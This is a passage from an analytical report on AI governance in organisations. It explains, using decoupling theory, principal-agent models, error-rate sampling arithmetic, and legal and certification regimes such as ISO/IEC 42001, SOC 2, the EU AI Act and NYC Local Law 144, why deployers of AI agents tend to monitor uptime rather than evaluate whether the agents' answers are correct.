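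Share buybacks followed the same pattern. The board approves a plan to buy a stated number of the company's own shares, which investors like because it returns spare cash to them. The plan doesn't say when the company will buy the shares, so it can buy a fraction of them or none. Westphal and Zajac (2001) report in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* that US firms had announced more than $1 trillion of buybacks since 1987. They followed large corporations' plans over six years and found that companies were more likely to leave a plan unfulfilled if the chief executive had power over the board. Companies were also more likely to do so if their leaders had learned, from experience or from ties to other firms, that they could get away with it.

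Westphal and Zajac give two reasons why investors were slow to notice that companies might not carry out the buybacks they announced. An investor who doubts a plan will still want to buy if other investors are likely to take it seriously, and recent announcements had, on average, raised prices. Finance researchers had also published many studies of buyback announcements in that period without considering this possibility, so few people had any reason to check. Fashion also seems to have played a part. According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), investors reacted negatively to buyback announcements until the mid-1980s and positively afterwards, as beliefs about good corporate practice changed.

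These results apply only partly to AI. The motive for adopting a policy without following it is probably weaker in AI than in executive pay. A chief executive had a personal motive to leave a pay plan unused, but it is less obvious who at the insurer gains from wrong answers about flood damage. However, an unfollowed policy is harder to detect in AI. Researchers could check archives to see whether a company had made the grants or bought the shares, but there is no record of the insurer's error rate unless the insurer measures it.

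### Policies that people follow without result

Westphal and Zajac studied policies that companies did not carry out. Bromley and Powell argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that this problem is becoming less typical, because demands for accountability and transparency, and the growing influence of management science, press organisations to do what their policies require. The same demands keep extending to new areas, from the natural environment to staff morale, where it is often unclear what works. Organisations will then tend to carry out their policies faithfully without knowing whether they achieve anything, which is means-ends decoupling.

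They expect this to complicate internal structures, keep organisations in constant reform and divert resources from their main goals. At the insurer, the AI committee would add two working groups and a new framework every spring, and claims specialists would spend their Fridays filling in risk registers instead of reading the agent's answers. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a critique of earlier research. The claim that one kind of decoupling is more common than the other is a judgement, because nobody has counted both across a representative set of organisations.

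Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, extends the argument by claiming that fixing one kind of decoupling can worsen the other. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as those behind the labels on fair-trade coffee and certified timber. He calls a field opaque when observers struggle to see what participants do, work out what causes what, and measure the results. Cheating is easy in such a field, so the people who run a standard write concrete, uniform rules, attach strong rewards and penalties, and teach a fixed set of best practices. These measures make participants more likely to comply.

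But the field is opaque partly because its problems have many interacting causes and vary from place to place, and uniform rules work poorly under these conditions. Participants who must follow the rules exactly also lose the freedom to find a better way. Wijen cites farmers who complained that enforcing Fairtrade's ban on child labour could lower a family's income and so make it harder to send the children to school. Critics also said that a rule requiring small farmers to join cooperatives, which was meant to protect them, in some places strengthened the local cocoa bosses who exploited them. These cases illustrate how rules can undermine their goals but don't establish how often this happens, and studies of what sustainability standards achieve have conflicting results. Wijen thinks designers can reduce the trade-off by considering the wider system when they write the main rules, encouraging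 participants to adopt the goal as their own, and allowing separate standards for different conditions.

An AI standard could easily have the same problem. A rule such as "Keep logs for twelve months and hold a committee meeting every quarter" is concrete, applies equally to a bank and a hospital, and takes an inspector ten minutes to verify. Customers need a rule such as "Make sure the agent describes insurance cover correctly", but an inspector would have to know the policy wording to check it.

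### How opaque AI deployment is

Wijen's argument applies to AI deployment only if deployment is opaque in his sense. The degree of opacity differs between practices, causes and outcomes, and between outsiders and the deployer.

Outsiders can see very little of a deployer's practices. A client of the insurer cannot tell whether specialists read the agent's answers or only say they do. Even insiders can lack information, as some respondents to the hospital survey did about tests of their own models. The division of labour between companies also limits what each can see. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, describes developers who cannot see how customers use their models and deployers who cannot see how the developer designed them. The practices are hidden mainly because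 outsiders lack access, since software leaves records. An inspector with the insurer's traces and transcripts could reconstruct what the agent did on any day of the year. No certifier can do this for a cocoa harvest, because farm work mostly leaves no such records.

Causes are harder to establish because agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, developers update the underlying models, and customers change what they ask. Yet a deployer can run experiments that would be very difficult on farms. The insurer could send half of its questions, chosen at random, through a new guardrail and have specialists check 1,000 answers from each half. If they found 50 wrong answers without the guardrail and 30 with it, the estimated improvement would be 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.7. This method works for tools that act on single answers, but not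 for a committee or a code of ethics, because the insurer has only one of each. Finding out whether those reduce errors would require comparing many companies.

How easily an organisation can verify an AI agent's work depends heavily on the task. A specialist can check an answer about burst pipes against the insurance policy in a few minutes. If the agent advises managers on strategy, the results may take years to appear and may have many other causes.

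The insurer's field is opaque to outsiders but fairly clear to insiders who look. Wijen's theory would explain why an outside standard for AI might secure compliance without correct answers. It does much less to explain why a deployer with transcripts and experts in the same building does not have the experts read the transcripts. Meyer and Rowan had already warned that opacity is not a fixed property of the work, because organisations and those around them often redefine their output in ways that make it harder to inspect. American schools did this when they moved from specific training, judged by strict criteria, to vaguer services judged by certificates. A deployer that describes its agent's purpose as "improving customer engagement" has made a similar move, intentionally or not.

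### What studies of AI companies report

Deng and colleagues reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025 on "responsible AI", a label for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. These studies show a change over time that resembles the one Bromley and Powell described. In the earlier studies, researchers often found a gap between a company's AI principles and its engineers' daily work. Some staff had discovered bias in their systems by accident, or tested for it only because one colleague cared. From about 2023, researchers report dedicated jobs, steering committees, compulsory checklists, internal audits and, at some companies, documentation targets that count in employees' performance reviews.

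Organisations face outside pressure from both regulation and published guidance. European practitioners often trace their awareness of AI safety to data protection law, and practitioners in several countries say they use the threat of regulation to win budgets from their superiors. Companies have adapted published guides and toolkits, including Google's guidebook for designers and NIST's risk framework.

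A team can do enough fairness work to satisfy an auditor who asks only whether it was done, without doing it well. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI a low priority compared with building and releasing products, and more than 120 report that the people who do the work lack the necessary training. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results to justify the model. In another, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex, which often fails because other columns, such as occupation, carry much of the same information.

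The older form of decoupling, between formal policy and daily practice, also persists. In finance, recruitment and health care, where law already applies, companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Review boards for AI systems remain uncommon, and those that exist often lack clear authority.

Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator without materially changing its practices or the risk. They draw the idea partly from Lauren Edelman's research on employers and anti-discrimination law, and write that similar dynamics may already be emerging in AI. Their cautious wording is appropriate given the studies' methods. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops,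 with some overlap. In three, researchers observed and questioned people as they worked, and two were controlled experiments.

Many staff said in interviews that they fear their work is turning into a box-ticking exercise, but interviews cannot show whether products became safer after a company set up a committee. Only two of the 161 studies were experiments, so researchers know a great deal about how AI practitioners describe their procedures but very little about what those procedures achieve. Most of the studies also concern predictive systems, so their findings may not hold for agents built on language models. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which probably helped them understand the industry but also connects them to one of the companies in it.

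### Faking or muddling through

Staff who lack time, training and authority are in a different position from a chief executive who announces a pay plan and leaves it unused. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) criticise research in the tradition of Westphal and Zajac for treating decoupling as calculated deception. In their study of multinational companies, firms under the same pressures decoupled for different reasons. Managers faked compliance when it suited their interests and outsiders knew much less than the firm did. When outsiders wanted incompatible things and managers disagreed about what was required, policy and practice diverged without anyone planning it, which the paper calls "muddling through".

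The insurer's lawyers might want the agent to refuse doubtful questions, while the sales department wants quick, friendly answers and the compliance office wants a record of everything. The insurer could partly satisfy each of them with a guardrail, a faster model and a logging system. Nobody would have decided against measuring the error rate, but no department would be responsible for doing it.

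Much of what Deng and colleagues report fits this description better than it fits deception. Practitioners complain of unclear ownership, teams that are too small, and legal and engineering colleagues who cannot explain their requirements to one another. But most of the interviewees were engineers, designers and specialists, who know more about their own constraints than about their executives' intentions. At least one study in the review points the other way. Practitioners in that study said their organisations had told them to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, when they could have been looking for harmful bias. Agents are also new, and some of today's gaps may close within a year as firms start testing, in which case those gaps were never decoupling.

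One way to tell the readings apart is to offer managers the missing information for free. If a university offered to mark 400 of the insurer's answers at no charge, managers who have been muddling through would probably accept and act on the result, perhaps with some embarrassment. Managers who prefer not to know would decline, citing a problem such as confidentiality. Nobody appears to have run this test on AI deployers. The distinction matters because an organisation that is muddling through needs someone to take charge of checking the answers, while one that is faking needs an inspector it cannot refuse.

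A policy that starts as pretence can become real practice. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik followed a government agency in a post-Communist country that formally adopted a new budgeting method but kept allocating money the old way. To make the new method look credible, the agency hired people who were trained in it and believed in it. As they grew in number and influence and the older officials lost ground, the agency began to use the new method in practice. Researchers call this *recoupling*. Meyer and Rowan had described professionals as helping to protect the formal structure from scrutiny, but in this agency they brought daily practice into line with it.

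In the single agency Tilcsik studied, change came only after newcomers had stayed long enough to displace another group of staff and run the agency. AI companies have at least taken the first step by creating specialist jobs, and some developers now describe fairness testing as a habit. However, Deng and colleagues also report that many of these jobs are insecure and that burnout is common, and in some studies practitioners said their colleagues chose better-resourced work elsewhere in the company. These specialists may therefore not stay long enough to bring about similar change.

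## Why monitoring costs an organisation less than evaluation

A deployer can end up with plenty of monitoring and little evaluation even if nobody there worries about appearances. Monitoring takes less money and staff time than evaluation, and its results seldom require anyone to postpone a launch. These differences explain much of the gap, but they do not excuse a deployer that has never checked any answers.

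### What each activity requires

Most companies that deploy an AI agent already use software that records errors and delays in their websites and databases. Extending it to the agent mostly means connecting a vendor's product and choosing which charts to display. The vendor can define the measures in advance because a failed request looks much the same at an insurer and an airline. Monitoring does not delay the release because the software starts collecting data when the agent goes live.

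Monitoring also gives engineers information they can act on. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, a 2026 report by a company that sells monitoring software, draws on records from more than a thousand customers' AI systems. In February 2026, 5% of calls to language models returned an error, and 60% of those errors occurred because the customer had exceeded a limit on requests. An engineer can respond by spacing out the requests or buying more capacity, without knowing anything about insurance. The report's seven main findings include which models customers use, how long their prompts are and how often calls fail, but none gives the share of answers that were correct. This kind of monitoring doesn't require anyone to read what the agent wrote. Datadog estimated the length of prompts from the number of characters, to avoid collecting sensitive data.

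Evaluation can't start until someone has defined a right answer. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who work on products built on language models. Thirteen of them struggled to decide what to measure or what counted as good. One had called a meeting where the designers, product managers and engineers turned out to be talking about different things. They settled on "groundedness", meaning that an answer rests on the customer's own documents, because they objected to it least. Groundedness would be a poor standard for the insurer, because an agent could quote the flood clause accurately and overlook the exclusion two pages later.

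Someone with the right expertise then has to apply the definition. Pan and colleagues describe two teams in regulated fields, one working on approvals from health insurers, that spent months collecting and labelling cases because no public data existed. Teams in the same study considered the cost of running even the most powerful models negligible compared with paying doctors or senior engineers. Companies also can't easily share the work. One developer's clients each had their own tools and local ways of talking to customers, so no standard test suited them all. People interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said that specialists are expensive to recruit and that co-workers asked to test a product find the testing boring.

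At the insurer, the engineers can run a test but need the claims specialists, who don't control the release, to say which answers are right. Someone has to bring the two groups together and may have to argue for the time. Ten of the 19 interviewees had campaigned inside their organisations for evaluation, and one described the work as "95% communication". Price also affects the choice of evaluation vendor. In VentureBeat's June survey, 28% of respondents chose mainly on cost, 27% on ease of integration and 24% on accuracy, though differences this small could be chance.

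Evaluation can also uncover faults that nobody knew about. Customers notice an outage whether or not the insurer has a dashboard, so recording it reveals little that could embarrass anyone. But if a test finds that 6% of answers are wrong, a manager who launches anyway will have to explain why, and a customer's lawyer may one day ask for the results. One interviewee asked her colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 for groundedness. The best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody replied when she asked whether they would withdraw the product. Another interviewee said that when test results arrived late in development, colleagues released the product regardless, and nobody ever paid to repair the known faults.

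A team may also ignore a bad score for the more innocent reason that it doesn't know what to fix. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning results into improvements, often because they couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the instructions, the document search or the model. This makes evaluation less valuable than testing ordinary software, where a failed test often points to the faulty part. Evaluation still has value because a team can act on a bad score without knowing its cause, by delaying a launch or keeping the agent away from flood questions.

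### How many answers the insurer would have to check

Suppose the insurer's specialists mark *n* randomly drawn, independent answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

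*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same rule when a side effect hasn't appeared in a trial. A drug that caused no liver failure in 300 patients might still cause it in one patient in 100. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a slightly more general formula that allows other levels of confidence. At 90% confidence, the insurer would need about 230 clean cases to rule out an error rate of 1%, compared with about 300 at 95%.

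The table is based on an assumed 15 minutes per case. That is longer than a quick approval takes, because the specialist has to find the policy wording, write down a verdict with reasons and sometimes ask a colleague.

| Error rate to rule out | Wrong answers a month at that rate | Clean cases needed | Specialist hours | Hours a year if the model changes four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 60 | 15 | 60 |
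| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 75 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3,000 | 750 | 3,000 |

Seventy-five hours is about two weeks' work for one specialist, and 750 hours is nearly five months'. The insurer has to repeat this work when the model changes, because the old result describes the agent before the change. Four changes a year is plausible. More than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data used three or more models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of them within a month of its release. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break the agent.

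These figures are also minimums, because a good agent can easily make an error during the test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of answering all 300 cases correctly. A test that allows one error needs about 475 cases to support the same conclusion. The cases must also be independent, because 300 versions of the same burst-pipe question would provide very little evidence about how the agent answers questions on borrowed cars.

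Discovering that an agent is bad costs much less than proving that it is good. If 5% of the insurer's answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer, and checking the sample takes 15 hours. Cost is therefore a fair explanation for why the insurer has never shown that its error rate is below 0.1%, but a poor one for why nobody has read 60 answers.

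### How rewards steer effort towards what managers can count

The people who would do the evaluation also have other work, some of which is easier for their superiors to see. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how an employer should reward someone who has several tasks when it can measure only some of them. The main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes argue that the teacher will drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may produce more goods of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

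A simplified version of the model leaves out the employer's choice of pay and the employee's dislike of risk. A manager at the insurer divides her effort between monitoring, *e*₁, and evaluation, *e*₂. Each unit of effort brings her a reward, *b*₁ for monitoring and *b*₂ for evaluation, which may include a bonus, praise or her own satisfaction in good work. Her payoff is

*b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ − ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + 2*g**e*₁*e*₂)

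The part after the minus sign is the burden of the work on her, which grows faster the more she does. The number *g* describes how the two tasks interact. If *g* is positive, the tasks compete, so an hour spent on dashboards makes the next hour of evaluation harder to fit in.

She increases her effort on each task until one more unit would cost her as much as it brings in. This gives two equations, *b*₁ = *e*₁ + *g**e*₂ and *b*₂ = *e*₂ + *g**e*₁. Solving them for evaluation gives

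*e*₂ = (*b*₂ − *g**b*₁) / (1 − *g*²)

Let *g* be 0.5 and both rewards 0.4. She then puts 0.27 units of effort into each task. Suppose the board starts asking for the dashboard every month, which raises the reward for monitoring to 0.7. Her effort on monitoring rises to 0.67, and her effort on evaluation falls to 0.07, although nobody has cut the reward for evaluation or told her to do less of it. Her total effort has risen from 0.53 to 0.73, so she appears to be working harder on AI safety. If the reward for monitoring reached 0.8, she would stop evaluating.

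The result depends on the sign of *g*, which is negative if monitoring makes evaluation easier. This can happen because the logs supply the answers that specialists mark. If *g* is −0.5, the same rise in the reward for monitoring increases evaluation effort from 0.8 to 1.0. Either sign is realistic. The tasks compete when three engineers have to build the logging and the tests in the same month, but each probably helps the other once the logging runs by itself and claims specialists do the marking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's full model, an employer should likewise reward the measurable task more strongly if it complements the other one.

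Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when the tasks compete and the unmeasured one matters a lot, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. This works only if employees will do some of the unmeasured work anyway, and the model assumes that people enjoy working up to a point. Their other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. At the insurer, the manager whose bonus depends on uptime would not also be in charge of marking answers.

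Nobody appears to have measured these rewards at AI deployers, so the evidence for the model is indirect and comes from what companies want their agents to achieve. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 80% built agents to raise productivity and 12% to reduce risk. They point out that a team can measure productivity by timing a task, while a reduction in risk takes much longer to show. But companies may simply care more about productivity, in which case ease of measurement explains little of the difference. Paying staff for evaluation could also backfire if managers count tests and staff respond by writing hundreds of easy ones.

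### When monitoring is the sensible choice

Despite the argument so far that a lack of evaluation is a failing, a deployer might have good reasons to spend its money on monitoring live use instead. Tests may predict live behaviour badly, models may change so often that results are soon out of date, and customers may ask things that no test writer foresaw.

There is evidence for all three. In VentureBeat's June survey, the most common complaint about automated evaluation was that it agreed poorly with real outcomes, and Datadog's figures show that companies take up new models quickly. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said she didn't know what good output looked like until the product was in use, and another considered standard benchmarks almost useless for his purposes. Van der Maden and colleagues conclude that informal checks, in which developers try the product and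 judge it by feel, may be a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems.

Whether monitoring is a better use of resources than evaluation depends largely on how quickly the organisation discovers failures. Suppose one in ten new versions of the insurer's agent is faulty, and a faulty version gets an extra 5% of answers wrong, or about 167 a day. A test that takes 75 hours of work catches half of the faulty versions. If customers complain at once and the insurer restores the old version after two days, a fault that reaches customers causes about 333 wrong answers. The test then prevents 17 wrong answers per release on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 333), a small benefit for that much work. If the fault takes 60 days to surface, it causes 10,000 wrong answers, and the same test prevents 500 per release on average.

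An agent that writes software is close to the first case, because faulty code often visibly fails to run. False assurances about flood cover belong to the second case, and some will stay hidden for much longer than 60 days. The harm may also be impossible to undo, since restoring the old version of the agent doesn't pay for repairs to a customer's flooded kitchen.

Even where this objection holds, it justifies only some kinds of monitoring. If prepared tests can't anticipate what customers will ask, the obvious response is to use online evaluation rather than rely on the completion rate.

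### Which explanation fits the data

The sensible-choice explanation, the multitask model and decoupling all predict more monitoring than evaluation. They differ in what else they predict.

| | Sensible choice | Rewards for countable work | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the organisation monitor? | Signs of wrong answers, such as complaints and marked samples | Whatever managers count | Whatever outsiders expect to see |
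| Do alerts change releases? | Yes, promptly | Yes for outages, seldom for wrong answers | Seldom |
| Where does effort go? | Where errors do most harm | Where results are easiest to count | Where clients, boards or regulators look |

Data on what organisations monitor are evidence against the general explanation that they are choosing sensibly. Most of the organisations in VentureBeat's June survey had no automated check on whether live answers were right. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports stronger evidence from a survey of IT professionals, of whom 62% used agents to diagnose outages but 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output. The right diagnosis should be fairly easy to obtain, because whoever repairs the system usually learns what was wrong with it. Someone only has to record the agent's diagnosis and compare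 it with what the repair revealed.

Alerts seem to change what companies deploy. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries by Sinch, a communications software company. The share that had withdrawn agents was higher, at 81%, among organisations with the most mature governance. Sinch's chief product officer attributes this to better monitoring, which lets those organisations see failures sooner. They may also run more agents and so have more to withdraw. Either way, so many withdrawals are difficult to explain if companies monitor only for show. In 16% of cases, companies withdrew agents because nobody could work out what had gone wrong.

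The survey doesn't show how the companies found out. The most common trigger was exposure of customer data, which software, a customer or a journalist could have discovered. The colleagues who wouldn't say whether they would withdraw their product over a bad score are only one counterexample.

The evidence on where organisations direct their effort is mixed. Pan and colleagues found that teams often release agents to their own employees first, where mistakes do less damage, and place tighter restrictions on agents that customers use. This suggests that teams take more care where mistakes could do more harm, but the same pattern would appear if they cared mainly about their reputation with customers. Independent US hospitals test far fewer of their predictive models than hospitals in larger systems, although a missed case of sepsis is just as dangerous in either. Money and staff probably explain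 that difference better than potential harm or concern for reputation.

VentureBeat also asked respondents for their main measure of success in evaluation. Consistency, meaning the same verdict on the same behaviour every time, came first with 36%, followed by fewer failures with 18% and compliance with 11%. If outside audiences were the main driver, more respondents should have chosen compliance, unless they were reluctant to admit it. The preference for consistency fits the multitask model, because a company can measure consistency without knowing any of the right answers, and a model judge that is wrong in the same way every time would score perfectly. But an inconsistent test is useless, so a careful company might reasonably aim for consistency first.

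On present evidence, cost and a preference for work that can be counted explain most of the pattern. Light testing is also a sensible way to save money where failures appear quickly and are easy to reverse. Decoupling may widen the gap, but we can't tell from these surveys, because the systems that could do the most harm are usually also the ones that outsiders see. The insurer could separate the effects of harm and visibility by comparing two of its own agents. One estimates how much money to set aside for claims, and although no client ever sees its estimates, an error could cost millions. The other tells website visitors when the branches open. If the insurer checks the second more closely, it is putting its effort where people will see the results rather than where errors would do the most harm.

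## How law, certification and procurement come to accept procedure as proof of safety

How thoroughly a deployer checks its AI system also depends on what clients, regulators and courts accept as evidence of care. If a written policy and a certificate satisfy them, the deployer has little outside reason to pay for more. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar process in American employment law, where judges eventually came to look for compliance measures that firms had devised themselves. The early steps she described are already visible in AI, but it is too soon to look for the later ones, which took decades in American courts.

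### How employers came to define compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 made it illegal for employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), a podcast's summary of Edelman's work, such laws leave organisations to decide what compliance means because they are ambiguous, deal with an employer's procedures and are weakly enforced.

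Edelman's 1992 article used a national survey of 346 organisations to trace how employers responded between 1964 and 1989. Many copied the state, and *Legal Endogeneity and the Limits of Equal Opportunity* (Edelman, 2004) describes company rules that look like statutes, offices that look like government agencies and grievance procedures that look like courts. Few employers created a grievance procedure for discrimination complaints in the first years after the Act, but the number rose steeply in the mid-1970s. People came to see such procedures as evidence of compliance, although nothing in the Act required them.

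Edelman calls law *endogenous* because it takes part of its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. Her account has six stages. Lawyers and consultants tell managers about the risks a new law creates. Firms respond by adopting visible structures, and other firms copy them. Managers then interpret the law in light of their business aims. Employees learn their rights from the firm's structures, which affects the disputes they bring and how lawyers argue them. Finally, judges accept the structures as signs that the employer obeyed the law.

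For the first stage, Edelman gives figures on jury awards for wrongful dismissal. Managers repeatedly read in personnel journals that a typical award was half a million dollars. She and two colleagues checked the verdicts in the two states most sympathetic to employees and found medians of $93,750 in California and $100,000 in Michigan. Lawyers and consultants, who sold protection against such claims, stood to gain from the larger figure. For the third stage, she cites a study which found that staff handling discrimination complaints tended to treat them as personality clashes or poor management, and to settle them with counselling or a transfer. This often satisfied the employee but drew attention away from the legal question. The insurer would be doing much the same if it recorded a complaint about false flood advice as a customer service problem and sent the customer a voucher.

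### How judges came to accept the structures

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the last stage on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded how the judge had treated 45 kinds of structure, such as handbooks and grievance procedures. The study counted a judge as *deferring* to a structure if the judge used it as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether it worked or despite strong evidence that it did not.

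*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes the case of a woman who said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy told her to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged both flaws but ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do". In another case, the court was more demanding. A power company said its rule against employing relatives prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The court examined how the company had used the rule, found that the company had often ignored it for men with wives on the staff, and ruled for the woman.

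Deference became more common. District courts, which try cases, deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. Appeal courts in the sample never deferred before 1980, but by the mid-1990s they did so in almost 30% of opinions. Edelman and colleagues found that a judge was most likely to defer when the employee lacked clout and when the ruling depended on something nobody could observe, such as the employer's motives.

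Employees did much worse when judges deferred. Krieger and colleagues' statistical model implies that each structure a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. Employees won at least something in 43% of cases, and one instance of deference would reduce that average chance to about 20%. The effect was nearly as large as when a judge had examined a structure and found it adequate.

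Written opinions cannot show whether deference led to the ruling or the judge decided first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that judges were only justifying decisions they had already made. The link between deference and the ruling was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held when employers asked the court to end a case without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour. Another limit of the study is that the students recorded whether judges examined a policy, not whether it worked, so some of the policies that judges accepted without examination may have been good ones.

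### Audits of the control system

Judges see a firm's policies only after something has gone wrong, but auditors examine them every year. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits were spreading from company accounts to hospitals, universities and public services, and that what auditors examined was changing. They could rarely inspect all of a hospital's work, so they inspected its system for controlling that work. Organisations responded by building systems that were easy to audit, and an audit could then reassure everyone even if nobody had looked closely at how patients were treated.

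Auditing the control system is cheaper than checking the work, and it is reasonable if that system includes a good test. If the insurer's specialists mark 400 random answers a month, an auditor who confirms this and re-marks a few learns a lot about the agent. Power's argument is strongest when neither the organisation nor the auditor checks the answers. The argument is an interpretation of how auditing developed, mainly in Britain, and does not establish what share of audits have this fault.

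### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 certify

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for an AI *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation manages its AI. To be certified, an organisation must write an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. The standard's list of controls includes testing AI systems and recording events, but the organisation chooses its own test criteria. The certifier checks that the criteria exist and that staff apply them, but does not assess whether the agent's answers are correct. An insurer that considered 90% accuracy good enough for flood questions, wrote down its reasons and tested accordingly could hold the same certificate as one that required 99.9%.

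A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security. The company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or *processing integrity*, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. For a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over several months, perhaps by checking that a sample of 25 people who had left the company had lost access to its computers.

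That is a substantive check on whether former employees can access customers' data, and clients have good reason to want it. It provides no evidence about what an agent tells customers who borrow a car. Processing integrity comes closest to covering this, but companies can leave it out. Even if they include it, the accountants examine the company's controls over accuracy, such as whether a monthly review took place, and would not normally judge for themselves how well the agent interprets insurance policies.

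Corporate buyers have practical reasons to accept such documents anyway. A purchasing department with 300 suppliers cannot test every supplier's software, but it can email all of them to ask for a SOC 2 report. It would be more useful to ask a supplier of AI agents how many wrong answers it found in its last test and what it changed as a result. But the buyer would need someone who could understand the reply, and probably couldn't compare it with other suppliers' replies, because each would have tested something different.

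### The EU AI Act's division of duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It divides these duties between the deployer and the *provider*, the company that builds or commissions a system and markets or uses it under its own name.

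| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test the system against measures chosen in advance, assess its conformity with the Act | Follow the provider's instructions; some deployers must also assess effects on fundamental rights |
| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level and state it in the instructions | No express duty to test it |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Assign competent people with the authority to do so |
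| Logs | Build in automatic recording | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| During use | Collect and analyse data on performance | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents |

Most of the deployer's duties produce something an inspector can see, such as logs or the name of an overseer. The provider has the express duty to test for accuracy. This division works for a product like a medical scanner, which the manufacturer can test on behalf of every hospital. It works less well for agents, because the provider does not know each deployer's rules and customers. The Act partly allows for this by treating deployers as providers if they substantially modify a high-risk system or put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. A health insurer that connected a general-purpose chatbot to its files and used it to price policies would therefore take on the duty to test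 it.

The deployer's duties could still lead to substantive checks. The Act requires an overseer with competence and authority, who might be a specialist who reads conversations every week and can switch the agent off. But the wording is loose enough that a company could instead appoint a manager who has never opened the logs and consider itself compliant, at least until a regulator or court disagrees.

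The provider's duties are also open to interpretation, since the Act sets no figure for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, providers assess their own conformity. A provider that follows officially recognised European technical standards also gets a legal presumption that it meets the requirements those standards cover. The EU's legislators wrote this presumption into the Act, whereas the judges in Edelman's history came to make a similar one gradually and often without noticing. The presumption's effect will depend on whether the standards require serious tests of accuracy or mostly documents.

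Probably none of these duties would apply to the insurer in this report's example, because its agent answers questions about home and car insurance, which the high-risk list does not include. The Act would mainly ensure that the insurer's customers know they are dealing with an AI.

The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The 2024 text set most high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A company should check the current text of the Act before relying on the original date.

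### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City began enforcing a narrower law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. It applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool.

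The auditor's main task is to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of the men who apply and 18% of the women, the ratio is 0.6. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish this ratio but does not require it to change or stop using the tool, however low the ratio is. A low ratio could still help an applicant sue under other laws. The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

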